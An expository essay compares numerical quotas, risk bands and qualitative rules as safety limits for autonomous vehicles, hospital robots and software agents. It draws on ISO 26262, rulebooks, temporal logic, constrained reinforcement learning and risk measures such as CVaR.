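# Numerical quotas and qualitative safety limits for autonomous systems

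## Quotas, risk bands and rules: the forms a limit can take

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act without a person directing each step, such as delivery robots, driverless cars and software agents that run commands on a computer. Whoever builds, buys or regulates such a system sets limits on what it may do. Some limits are counts, such as a maximum number of vehicles or incidents. Others sort situations into bands of risk and specify how to handle each band. Still others are rules that always hold, even if they rarely come into play. Requirements engineers, safety engineers, lawyers and ethicists each study part of the choice between these forms, and their vocabularies only partly overlap.

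An invented case makes the forms easier to compare. A hospital uses wheeled robots to carry linen, meals and medicines through its corridors, and the operator wants them "not to get in the way of care". Nobody on the staff would disagree with that, and nobody could program it as it stands. The operator might write it down in any of these ways:

- The robots may block a corridor for more than a minute at most five times per shift.
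- At most ten robots may operate in the building.
- A blockage near the emergency room ranks as "high" risk, and any route or stop that could cause one needs prior approval.
- A robot always clears the way for a resuscitation team.

The limit of five blockages is a quota, meaning a hard limit on the number of events, actions or units in a period, with each counting as one. A seventy-second blockage outside the laundry counts the same as a ten-minute blockage outside intensive care. The limit of ten robots is an exposure cap, which is a quota on how much a system operates (vehicles, hours, areas) rather than on what goes wrong, so ten robots comply with it even if they behave badly.

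The "high" label is a risk band, a named range of severity and likelihood with a required treatment. A band takes more work to apply than a quota because someone has to decide beforehand which corridors belong in it, but that person can consider what is behind the doors. The duty to clear the way for a resuscitation team is a non-counting constraint, a rule that forbids or requires a behaviour in a given situation, however often the situation arises. The team may come through a particular corridor only twice a year, but a robot that blocks it once has broken the rule, regardless of its record on other days.

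Numerical limits can also account for severity. A risk budget limits the sum of harms, each weighted by its size. The hospital might assign one point to each minute of blockage outside the laundry and fifty to each minute outside intensive care, and allow a hundred points per shift. Consequence classes instead group outcomes of similar severity under one frequency limit, so the hospital might set a weekly limit for late meals and a yearly limit for delayed treatments. A mixed design combines counts or budgets with risk bands and non-counting constraints.

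Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents had injured a person. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that such interference often involves no dangerous movement. A car that cannot handle a situation safely stops where it is, which lowers the risk of a crash but can leave a fire engine stuck behind it. They propose a qualitative rule that the car must pull out of the travel lanes when a fire truck with its siren and lights on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates. They favour this rule partly because design teams usually lack the resources to analyse every hazard a car might create for the rest of a city.

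### Numerical or qualitative, hard or soft

People often run two distinctions together here. Whether a limit is numerical or qualitative depends on how someone wrote it. Whether it is hard or soft depends on what compliance looks like. A system either keeps a hard limit or breaks it, whereas it can come closer to a soft one or fall further short, and someone has to judge how short is too short. The hospital can have all four combinations:

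| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | At most ten robots in the building | Aim for fewer than five blockages per shift |
| Qualitative | Always clear the way for a resuscitation team | Do not get in the way of care |

The ninth rule of the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) contains no figure, but it is as firm as any numerical limit because it leaves no room for partial compliance. It covers accidents that a vehicle can no longer avoid. It strictly prohibits any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another.

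A numerical limit can be merely advisory. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022 and since amended, include a footnote that gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an "indicative" criterion for allowing a system onto the market. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can demonstrate an absence of unreasonable risk in comparison with similar transport services. All manufacturers must therefore meet the qualitative standard, whether or not they use the figure.

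The same rules contain a requirement that is full of numbers and counts nothing. On urban and rural roads a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. This is a non-counting constraint, and the figures only mark out the situation in which it applies. (Even here a manufacturer may depart from the listed parameters, provided it documents its own and shows that they leave no unreasonable risk.)

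### Risk, and what the standards mean by safety

Standards for road vehicles define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) find this definition in both ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions of electronic systems, and ISO Guide 51, a guide for people who draft safety standards. A robot that delays lunch every day and a robot that delays a resuscitation once in ten years might have similar risk, depending on how one weighs the two delays. An average over both can also hide tail risk, the harm in the worst small share of cases.

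ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts", so its definition of safety depends on a moral judgement. Salem and colleagues observe that the standard contains no explicit criterion for acceptable risk, even as a basis for its integrity levels, which grade hazards by severity, exposure and controllability. Engineers could accept this while a human driver was able to overrule the machine, because the driver's abilities served as the benchmark, but there is no agreed replacement for a car that drives itself.

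One candidate is positive risk balance, the criterion that a system should cause no more harm overall than the human performance it replaces. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving set a slightly stricter version, which justifies licensing a system only if it is expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen reject positive risk balance as a sole criterion, largely because a comparable baseline for human driving is hard to establish.

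A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its use. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means in it. The argument can therefore rest on limits of any form. Koopman and Widen would require it to cover a set of safety constraints, only one of which is a ceiling on net risk.

### Where soft goals come from

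No test conclusively settles whether a risk is unreasonable or whether a robot is in the way of care. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system should do, calls such goals softgoals. John Mylopoulos and his colleagues used the term in the early 1990s, when they were looking for a way to handle qualities such as security or ease of use. Security is a matter of degree, unlike issuing a monthly statement, which a program either does or doesn't do, and the people paying for the program may disagree about what "secure" means.

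*The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of the group's textbook, applies the framework to a credit-card system. An NFR, or non-functional requirement, is a quality the system should have, such as security. The designer starts with "secure accounts", divides it into integrity, confidentiality and availability, then divides integrity into complete and accurate accounts, and continues until the parts suggest specific design choices. A semi-automatic algorithm then uses the chosen designs and the developer's own decisions to work out how well the higher-level goals are met.

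The group described success as "satisficed" instead of "satisfied". *A Never-Ending Story* (2025), a paper on misunderstandings about requirements, credits the term to Herbert Simon, who used it when an optimal solution cannot be reached. The usage has lasted, and *ToffA-DSPL* (2024), a paper on families of adaptable software, defines a hard goal as one with a clearly defined level of satisfaction and a soft goal as one whose level of satisfaction is subjective and cannot be fully evaluated.

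A non-functional goal can be hard rather than soft. In *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options*, van Lamsweerde explains that engineers traditionally class "avoid disclosing sensitive information" as a non-functional requirement. It is still a hard goal, even though it contains no number, because one can always determine whether a system has met it.

A soft safety goal is one that a system can meet to a degree and that takes judgement to assess. It is still mandatory, so a hospital would be right to withdraw robots that kept getting in the way, even if nobody could say which blockage made them fail the goal.

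Van Lamsweerde also makes the case for putting numbers on soft goals. His example is a program that schedules meetings and has to find out when people are free, either by e-mailing them or by reading their electronic calendars. When he rates the two designs with pluses and minuses and passes the ratings up the tree of goals, both end up with the label "undetermined", which is not much help to anyone choosing between them. He puts part of the blame on the wording of the goals and adds what he calls a fit criterion to each. "As little interaction as possible" with participants acquires the criterion "at most 4 interactions per participant", with zero as the ideal. The score of a design on that goal is

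score = 1 − |ideal − actual| / maximum

so e-mail, which needs two interactions, scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. With four such goals weighted by importance, e-mail totals 0.74 and calendars 0.55, and the designer has an answer.

This turns a soft goal into a count, but it preserves differences that a quota ignores. With an ideal of zero and a maximum of five, the same formula gives a hospital shift with one blockage a score of 0.8 and a shift with five a score of zero, while the quota passes both. Van Lamsweerde also keeps the original sentence and writes the criterion underneath, so a reader can compare them. If an operator enters only "five per shift" into the dispatch software, the original sentence is lost.

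### What people want from counts, and from words

Still, an operator has good reasons to want the bare number. A patients' group with access to the corridor logs can check it without knowing anything about robotics. The dispatch software can block the release of an eleventh robot. Managers can compare this March with last March. And the supplier cannot excuse the sixth blockage of the shift as a reasonable one. That last advantage deserves more weight than it usually gets. Koopman and Widen remark that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to interpret a standard's definitions in whatever way costs least, and a word like "unreasonable" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

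These advantages depend on someone having defined what is to be counted. The definition must settle, for example, whether the minute starts again if a robot creeps forward ten centimetres after 59 seconds. Otherwise, a supplier who has to accept that a sixth blockage exceeds the limit can still dispute whether a particular stop was a blockage.

Software can enforce a list of permitted actions as easily as a numerical cap. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) derives both kinds of limit directly from softgoals for AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to use. "Cost efficiency" becomes a cap on tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The program warns at one threshold and rejects calls above another. "Contain agent actions" becomes a list of permitted folders, commands and web domains.

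Rules without numbers are harder to apply when the machine has to recognise the situation. A system can easily check whether a file path is inside a permitted folder, but it has to recognise a resuscitation team from the sight of people hurrying with a trolley. Koopman and Widen give the example of a vehicle whose training data contained too few people in yellow clothing. It might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. A non-numerical constraint is only as reliable as the system's ability to notice that it applies, which seems to me an engineering problem more than a flaw in the wording of any particular rule.

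*(Correction: the last sentence above should end at "notice that it applies"; the words after that are a drafting error and should be deleted.)*

People still use bands and rules because words can refer to context and reasons. The hospital's "high" band exists because of what happens in an emergency room. The purpose of the resuscitation rule is clear from the rule itself, so a programmer who meets an unforeseen case, such as a team running with equipment but no alarm sounding, can work out what the rule requires.

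Some of those reasons are not about the amount of harm. One carmaker had to recall a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen suppose, for the sake of argument, that rolling through reduced rear-end collisions and made the roads safer on balance. They think people would still be likely to see the system as an unreasonable risk because it automates a breach of traffic law, which a crash count does not measure.

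Written rules have the same problem as quotas when a judgement can't be made in advance. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving doubted that certain judgements can be. A choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, and courts judge such choices afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account. Similarly, a rule that a robot must always clear the way fails if the only space it can move into is where a patient is lying.

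No form of limit is perfect, so the operator often has to choose between a goal that takes judgement to apply and a number that anyone can check. Turning a soft safety goal into a count can lose some of its meaning and still improve results. A limit of five blockages per shift is a poor translation of "not to get in the way of care", but if the staff enforce the number and would have ignored the sentence, the corridors may be clearer.

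## Formal arguments: what a count leaves out

An operator who replaces "not to get in the way of care" with a limit on blockages throws information away, and a short proof shows that no choice of limit brings it back. Call the record of everything that happens in one period, such as a shift, a history h. Pick a type of event A, for instance "a robot blocks a corridor for more than a minute", and let N(h) be the number of events of type A in h. A quota on A with limit k accepts h if

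N(h) ≤ k

and rejects it otherwise.

If two histories have the same N, then N exceeds k in both or in neither, so any quota on A accepts both or rejects both. If the robots met some goal in one history and failed it in the other, no quota on A can agree with that goal in both cases, which completes the proof. The same argument applies when an operator sets quotas on several types of event at once, because the verdict then depends only on a list of counts, and two histories can have the same list.

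In the hospital, a manager who compares daily counts may even report the more harmful day as the safer one. Suppose the robots block five empty corridors on Monday and delay nobody. On Tuesday they block one corridor and delay a resuscitation team by 90 seconds. The operator wants a limit that accepts Monday and rejects Tuesday, but no limit on the count does this. A limit of five or more accepts both days, a limit between one and four accepts only Tuesday, and a limit of zero rejects both.

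The proof assumes that A is fixed. An operator who is allowed to redefine A can avoid the proof's conclusion, and much of the argument about quotas is over how well redefining A works.

### Six things a count can lose

Most obviously, a count of violations leaves out how severe each one was. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how they specified driving behaviour at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. A naive speed rule scores a drive 0 if the car stays below 45 km/h throughout and 1 otherwise. They call this rule "not very useful in practice", because a car may have to break the limit for a good reason and should then break it as little as possible. Their alternatives measure how long the car was over the limit, or multiply that time by how far its top speed exceeded the limit. For collisions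 with people, they measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the software still brakes when it cannot avoid the crash.

A count also leaves out context. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a motorway. In good weather and slow, dense traffic, the car can safely leave a short gap to the next car, but the same gap is dangerous in bad weather at high speed. A quota on short gaps would count both cases the same way.

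A count also leaves out who bears the harm. Five blockages on five different wards slightly inconvenience many people, whereas five outside the dialysis unit affect the same few patients every time. Weighting blockages by severity would not reveal this difference, because the totals may be identical.

A count also leaves out how events cluster. Staff can work around five blockages spread over eight hours, but five within ten minutes, in every corridor to the same lift, cut off part of the building. No sum of costs assigned moment by moment reflects this difference. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer can instead assign a cost to a whole run of the system, and that such a cost can express things that a sum over steps cannot.

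Counting also needs a threshold, and events below it are not counted. Under a one-minute limit, forty stops of 59 seconds add up to more than 39 minutes of obstruction but a count of zero. This can happen without cheating, since a supplier who tunes the robots to comply with the limit will naturally end up with many 59-second stops.

Finally, a robot that never leaves its charging bay has a perfect record on blockages, even though it makes no deliveries. Computer scientists can describe this kind of harm by omission precisely. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard division of requirements into safety and liveness. A requirement is a safety property if every violation shows up in some finite stretch of the record. A quota of five blockages is a safety property, because a sixth blockage violates it whatever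 happens later. A liveness property is one that no finite record can refute. The usual example is "Every request is eventually granted", because a robot that has not come by noon might still come at one o'clock. Every requirement that a system either meets or fails combines a safety part with a liveness part. Quotas on blockages and collisions cover at most the safety part, which is why a motionless robot can satisfy all of them.

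A deadline solves this problem. "Every meal arrives within 30 minutes" is a safety property, and the operator can count late meals. But the deadline has to apply to each meal. Boker and colleagues compare the longest response time with the long-run average. One wait of 31 minutes disproves the claim that no wait exceeds 30, but no finite record can disprove a claim about the long-run average, because later waits could always offset earlier ones. A hospital can check the average at the end of a shift, but then somebody has to decide when the measurement period ends.

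### Weights and exchange rates

A risk budget accounts for severity, which a count leaves out. Suppose that Monday's five blockages lasted two minutes each outside the laundry and that Tuesday's single blockage lasted a minute and a half outside intensive care. At one point per minute outside the laundry and fifty per minute outside intensive care, Monday uses 10 points and Tuesday uses 75, so Tuesday now correctly ranks as worse. However, both days are still within the budget of 100. To reject Tuesday, the operator would have to raise the intensive care rate to at least 67 points per minute.

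The choice of 67 rather than 50 needs a reason. A rate of 50 means that the hospital would accept fifty minutes of blocked laundry corridor to avoid one blocked minute outside intensive care, which staff could at least discuss. It is much harder to say how many late lunches equal a frightened visitor, or how many frightened visitors equal a delayed resuscitation. A single total requires an answer to both questions, and the weights supply one even if the designer declines to state it.

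The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when one reward function can stand in for several objectives R₁ to Rₖ. They consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and they require the single reward to rank all policies (ways of choosing actions) in the same order as the original objectives do. They prove that this is possible only if the objectives combine into a weighted sum,

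R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

with fixed weights. The result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group into one utility function. Outside degenerate cases it rules out some very ordinary instructions, such as "make as many deliveries as possible, provided that safety reaches a set level".

Ranking every policy is a strong requirement. If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank first, and that policy is fixed and involves no chance, a suitable reward always exists. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the order among the imperfect ones matters.

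### Priorities

Censi and colleagues rank rules to avoid setting exchange rates between them, such as how many crossed lines equal a collision. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. A car that meets an obstacle too late to stop will cross a double line to avoid hitting it, because the collision rule ranks above the lane rule.

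A regulator can leave two rules unranked, which makes some pairs of outcomes incomparable. But the car's planning software needed a complete order, so developers at nuTonomy refined the rulebook until it ranked everything.

In general, a designer cannot get the same effect with very large weights. Let x be the delay to resuscitation teams, measured as a real number of seconds, and let y be 1 if lunch is late and 0 if it is on time. Any increase in x is worse than a late lunch. Suppose a badness score B(x, y) reproduced this order. For every x, B(x, 1) is greater than B(x, 0), so some fraction lies in the gap between them. If x is less than z, then B(x, 1) is less than B(z, 0), so the gaps for different delays never overlap, and each contains a different fraction. There would then be at least as many fractions as possible delays, which is impossible because the fractions can be written in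 a numbered list and the real numbers cannot. So no such score exists.

The theorem does not apply to whole numbers. If the log records delays in whole seconds and at most 200 lunches can be late, the score 201 × seconds + late lunches preserves the strict priority order. This method helps less with trained systems, because a policy that chooses its actions partly at random can have any average delay within a range. Skalse and Abate show that a strict priority order over such averages cannot be expressed as a single reward, again except in degenerate cases.

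Strict priority has a cost of its own. Put "do not delay a resuscitation team" at the top and measure it by probability. Any trip through the hospital raises that probability a little, so the best policy is to stay in the charging bay, and the rules about meals and linen never come into play. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule r a threshold γ and replacing the violation with

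max{ρ(r) − γ, 0}

where ρ is a risk measure, a way of turning the range of possible violations into one number. All plans with a risk below γ now count as equal under that rule, and lower rules decide between them. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, turns the idea into a search algorithm and tests it on a simulated highway merge. The algorithm filters out plans that miss a threshold, and minimises the risk under a rule only if no remaining plan can meet its threshold.

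So the designer no longer has to compare a late lunch with a delayed resuscitation, but does have to say what chance of a delayed resuscitation is acceptable. Exchange rates between rules also return if designers merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, as Censi and colleagues allow. In one of their experiments, the choice of weight changed where the car switched lanes before a junction.

### Grades between 0 and 1

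In *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2016) instead grade how well a system satisfies a requirement. They start from linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, next or eventually. Ordinarily, a run of the system either satisfies a statement or doesn't, but in their version it gets a value between 0 and 1. One of their examples requires a system to grant each request immediately and maintain the grant for two steps. Doing both scores 1, an immediate grant that lasts one step scores ¾, and a late grant scores ¼.

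Discounting accounts for delays by making "eventually" worth less the longer it takes. If the hospital halves the grade for every ten seconds that a robot takes to clear the way, a response after ten seconds earns 0.5 and one after 90 seconds earns about 0.002. Stops shorter than a minute, which a one-minute threshold would ignore, also lower the grade.

The standard graded version of "and" takes the lower of two values, so a requirement on every response gets the grade of the worst response. One slow response then scores the same as twenty equally slow ones. The grade reflects how slow the worst response was but omits the number of slow responses, which is all that a count records.

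Averaging, which looks like the natural remedy, can make model checking undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every system and specification, whether the system reaches the required grade. Almagor and colleagues prove this for a logic that has even one discounting function and lets designers average the grades of two statements. They report a similar result for a logic with averages over time. Without averages, and with exponential discounting, the check is no harder in the worst case than for ordinary temporal logic.

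Other formal languages involve similar trade-offs. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective and conclude that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Several, including temporal logic, can each express a task that the others in that group cannot. A few can express everything that those below them in the expressiveness ordering can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise those few in general.

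### Averages and tails

Engineers rarely know in advance what a run will cost, so they often limit the average. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the usual form of this constraint:

E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, c is the cost, and d is the limit. The discount factor γ, which is unrelated to the threshold in a rulebook, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later costs count for less. E is the average over all possible runs. If c is 1 whenever the system enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, the left side is the expected number of unsafe entries, so the constraint is a quota on the average number per run.

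To enforce the limit, training algorithms commonly subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the system is over the limit and lowering it while the system is under. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. λ is again an exchange rate, but the algorithm derives it from the limit.

Suppose a system has a harm score of 0 on 90 of 100 runs and 100 on the other ten. Its mean score is 10, well below a limit of 25, but the mean over its worst tenth of runs is 100. A second system that scores 20 on every run has twice the average harm but a fifth of the harm in its worst tenth. If a score of 100 means a death, a designer who looks only at averages will choose the wrong system.

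Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures the tail directly. For a random cost f and a level α it is

CVaR = the smallest value, over all β, of β + E[max(f − β, 0)] / (1 − α)

CVaR is usually the mean of the worst 1 − α fraction of outcomes. With α = 0.9 and the costs above, the expression for the erratic system is β + 10 × 0.1 × (100 − β), which equals 100 for any β between 0 and 100. A CVaR limit of 25 therefore rejects the erratic system and accepts the dull one.

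Plain value at risk is the smallest cost that at least a share α of runs do not exceed. It fails badly here because it is 0, since 90 per cent of the runs have zero cost. Wongpiromsarn notes that value at risk does not measure severity beyond its cut-off.

CVaR may not suit every case. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) describes two roads to the same destination, where the road with the lower average cost also has the longer tail. They agree that a limit on the average can lead to the wrong choice of road, but they propose limiting the probability that a run costs more than some threshold. They argue that an insurer setting premiums needs the average size of the bad losses, whereas a maker of driverless cars has to guarantee an accident probability. That distinction is reasonable, but a limit on that probability is in effect a quota on bad runs,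 regardless of how bad each one is. If each of the ten bad runs cost 10,000 instead of 100, the probability of a bad run would stay at one in ten, while the mean would rise from 10 to 1,000.

### A prohibition is a quota of zero

Defenders of quotas have a good answer to much of this: "Never block a resuscitation team" is a quota on blocked resuscitation teams with k = 0, so counts and rules differ only in k. Liu and colleagues similarly call a constraint hard if its limit is the lowest possible cost, usually zero, and soft if its limit is higher. A higher limit on the average cost permits very costly events if they are rare enough. A limit of zero avoids this problem, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if the probability of a run with any cost is zero.

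An operator can rewrite any safety property as a quota of zero on the event "the record now contains a violation". Only requirements with a liveness part, such as eventual delivery with no deadline, cannot be rewritten this way.

The defender can also split the event types. If the limit is zero for blockages that delay a resuscitation team and five for all other blockages, Monday passes and Tuesday fails. This works for any finite set of distinguishable histories. In the worst case, the operator makes each unacceptable history its own event type, with a limit of zero.

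Sorting collisions into finer types can change what a machine does. Censi and colleagues tested their planning software on a car moving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead. They capped braking at 3.5 m/s², so the car needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When they treated all collisions alike, the software swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path left more room to brake. When they gave priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. That collision happened at a higher speed, so the finer distinction reduced the car's liability but made the crash somewhat more severe.

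Counts can therefore express safety goals. The proof shows only that a count cannot express a distinction that its event type ignores. The remaining disagreement is about whether people can list the right event types in advance and whether a machine can recognise them in operation.

The evidence is mixed on whether the relevant types can all be listed. The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, down to "do not scare farm animals". A list of 200 is long but manageable, which supports the defender. But those rules measure degrees of violation. Someone who relies on yes-or-no types alone needs a separate type for each combination of facts, and twenty yes-or-no facts about a blockage (is an alarm sounding, is there another route,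 is it night) produce more than a million types, each in need of a limit.

Liu and colleagues observe that people often don't know a task's constraints or find them hard to express mathematically, particularly when they depend on context and on an expert's own experience. The methods they survey are designed to infer the constraints from what experts do. In a simple grid world, for example, the program marks a region as off limits because the expert's path avoids it. This approach seems a weak guide to rare emergencies, since a month of recordings of hospital porters might not contain a single resuscitation.

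Some goals concern what a system could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring that an agent always be *able* to return to its starting point. After an uneventful night, a robot stuck in a dead end may have the same record of blockages as one parked beside a clear exit. To include this difference in a count, the operator would have to log the robots' positions and work out which escape routes were open.

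The quota of zero depends on recognizing blockages as much as the written rule does. But in the incident review afterwards, someone applying "do not get in the way of care" can condemn a kind of blockage that nobody had thought of, while someone using a list of types has to pass the shift and add the new type for next time.

None of these arguments shows how often the loss matters. The proof requires only one pair of histories that can't be distinguished by a count, and such pairs might be common or very rare. If one blockage in two hundred delays care, and that proportion stays the same as the total falls, then halving the blockages halves the delays and the crude count is a good guide. If the robots achieve a lower total by waiting beside the emergency room, where there is space, the count falls while the harm rises. Both cases are consistent with the mathematics, and an operator could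 tell which is happening only from records of actual blockages and their consequences.

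## Engineering analysis: frequency limits against risk bands

Carmakers manage the risk of electronic faults mainly with risk bands. An engineer who follows ISO 26262 lists the ways a function could malfunction and the driving situations where this could hurt someone, then grades each combination on three scales. Severity runs from 0, for no injury, to 3, for injuries that may kill. Exposure runs from 0 to 4 and reflects how often, or how much of the time, a car is in the situation. Controllability runs from 0 to 3, and a high grade means the driver and others have little chance of avoiding the harm.

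As Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, the engineer in effect adds the three grades and converts the total into a band. A total of 10 gives band D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The standard calls the bands automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, and the development methods attached to them become more demanding from A to D.

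*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant. A violent steering error falls into band D because not even a driver with both hands on the wheel can control it. A simple limit on steering force, which needs no camera, protects against this error. A gentle drift out of the lane is easy to correct and usually needs no band. Engineers can concentrate on faults that a driver cannot correct, without estimating a probability for each one.

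The grades leave room for argument, though. In the standard's examples, exposure grade 2 covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and grade 3 covers those that an average driver meets at least once a month. Krisper asks where the border lies, and notes that moving a borderline hazard from D to C can halve the development effort. Salem and colleagues add that the standard never quantifies the risk reduction required for each band. An engineer can therefore follow all the prescribed methods without knowing the resulting failure rate.

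### When nobody is driving

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), several of whom worked for companies developing automated driving, argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that this analysis suits a car with a driver much better than a car without one. The list of relevant situations is finite for a conventional function but practically infinite for a self-driving car, unless the car operates in a very restricted setting, so nobody can argue convincingly that the self-driving car's list is complete.

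Engineers can also no longer look up exposure in statistics on how people drive, because a self-driving car's exposure depends on its own earlier choices. A car that slows down before a blind corner spends less time in dangerous situations than one that doesn't.

When software drives the car, hazards become hard to separate from the events in which they do harm. Suppose a fault limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. A human driver who expects full braking may hit a pedestrian, so an engineer can list weak brakes as a hazard and ask how often a driver would need to brake harder than that. A self-driving car whose software detects the fault can keep a longer distance. If its designers also treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, the car will rarely need more than 4 m/s² anyway.

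The remaining objection is that the analysis fixes one frequency for each condition at the design stage and applies it everywhere, all year, even though snow is seasonal and pedestrians run into the road more often on some streets than on others.

The first of these problems may be more manageable than Warg and colleagues suggest. Werling and colleagues still list scenarios, but they start with only the factors that affect the consequences of a mistake. They leave rain until later, for example, because it makes late braking more likely but doesn't change what happens when the car hits something. Leaving out such factors shortens the list considerably, though they concede that they know of no method that can guarantee a complete list.

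Engineers also cannot add bands up. Under ISO 26262 they break each safety goal down into requirements on individual parts, and each part inherits the goal's band. Warg and colleagues point out that a goal in band A could lead to thousands of software elements, each in band A and each able to cause a violation, while the goal itself still counts as band A. If, to use an invented figure, the methods of band A kept dangerous faults to one per ten million hours in each part, five thousand parts would together produce one every 2,000 hours. Warg and colleagues accept that nobody intended this. The standard is based on the assumption that the design behind any one goal is fairly simple, which is true of most older car electronics but perhaps not of software that has to interpret a street.

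Werling and colleagues find a similar gap at the level of the whole car. ISO 26262 applies the same implicit criterion to each hazard, however many hazards a car has, although road users are exposed to the combined risk from all of them.

### The quantitative risk norm

Warg and colleagues propose to start from outcomes, which they divide into consequence classes, each with a maximum frequency. Their example has three classes of injury and three of less serious outcomes, such as dented bodywork or driving that forces someone else into an emergency manoeuvre. They do not set the actual limits, partly because what society and customers will accept is a political question.

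The next step is to sort all conceivable incidents into types, so that each incident belongs to exactly one. The example types depend on what the car hits and how fast. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h is one type, and a collision at between 10 and 70 km/h is another. Coming within a metre of a pedestrian or cyclist at more than 10 km/h, without contact, is also a type. Engineers must be able to design for each type. Separating collisions with haemophiliacs from those with other pedestrians would be pointless, because the car's sensors cannot tell them apart.

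Engineers then estimate how the incidents of each type divide among the classes, using accident research. If f(ν, I) is the frequency with which incidents of type I lead to consequences in class ν, the norm requires, for every class,

f(ν, I₁) + f(ν, I₂) + … + f(ν, Iₙ) < limit for ν

Each incident type becomes a safety goal of the form "keep collisions of this type below this frequency".

The following figures are invented. The limits per million hours are 5 light injuries, 2 moderate injuries and 0.2 deaths. The designers expect 5 slow collisions per million hours, of which 70 per cent cause light injuries and 30 per cent moderate ones. They also expect one faster collision per million hours, with a 20 per cent chance of a light injury, a 70 per cent chance of a moderate injury and a 10 per cent chance of a death.

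| Per million hours | Light | Moderate | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 slow collisions | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| From 1 faster collision | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Limit | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |

The design exceeds the moderate limit. If the designers keep the rate of faster collisions unchanged, the rate of slow collisions x must satisfy 0.3x + 0.7 < 2, which means x must be below about 4.3. They could instead keep the slow collisions at 5 and reduce the faster ones to about 0.71. That would also lower the death rate from 0.1 to 0.07, but this doesn't affect compliance with the norm, because the design already met the fatal limit.

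### A count refined by severity

The norm is still a count, but with a separate limit for each grade of harm. A plain quota of six collisions per million hours would allow the design above, but it would also allow one slow collision and five faster ones. That second mix clearly fails the norm because it produces 3.8 moderate injuries and 0.5 deaths. Unused allowance in the light class cannot offset an excess in the fatal class, so no one has to decide how many light injuries equal a death, as they would with a risk budget.

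The norm only partly makes up for the other things that a plain count loses. Near misses have their own type, which lowers the threshold for counting, but a pass at 1.1 metres is still not counted. The norm still ignores how collisions cluster, and a car that never leaves the kerb still complies with it. It captures context only through incident types, so a car that stops in front of a fire engine without touching anything is recorded only if someone has created a type for it. Koopman and Widen would handle that case with a rule.

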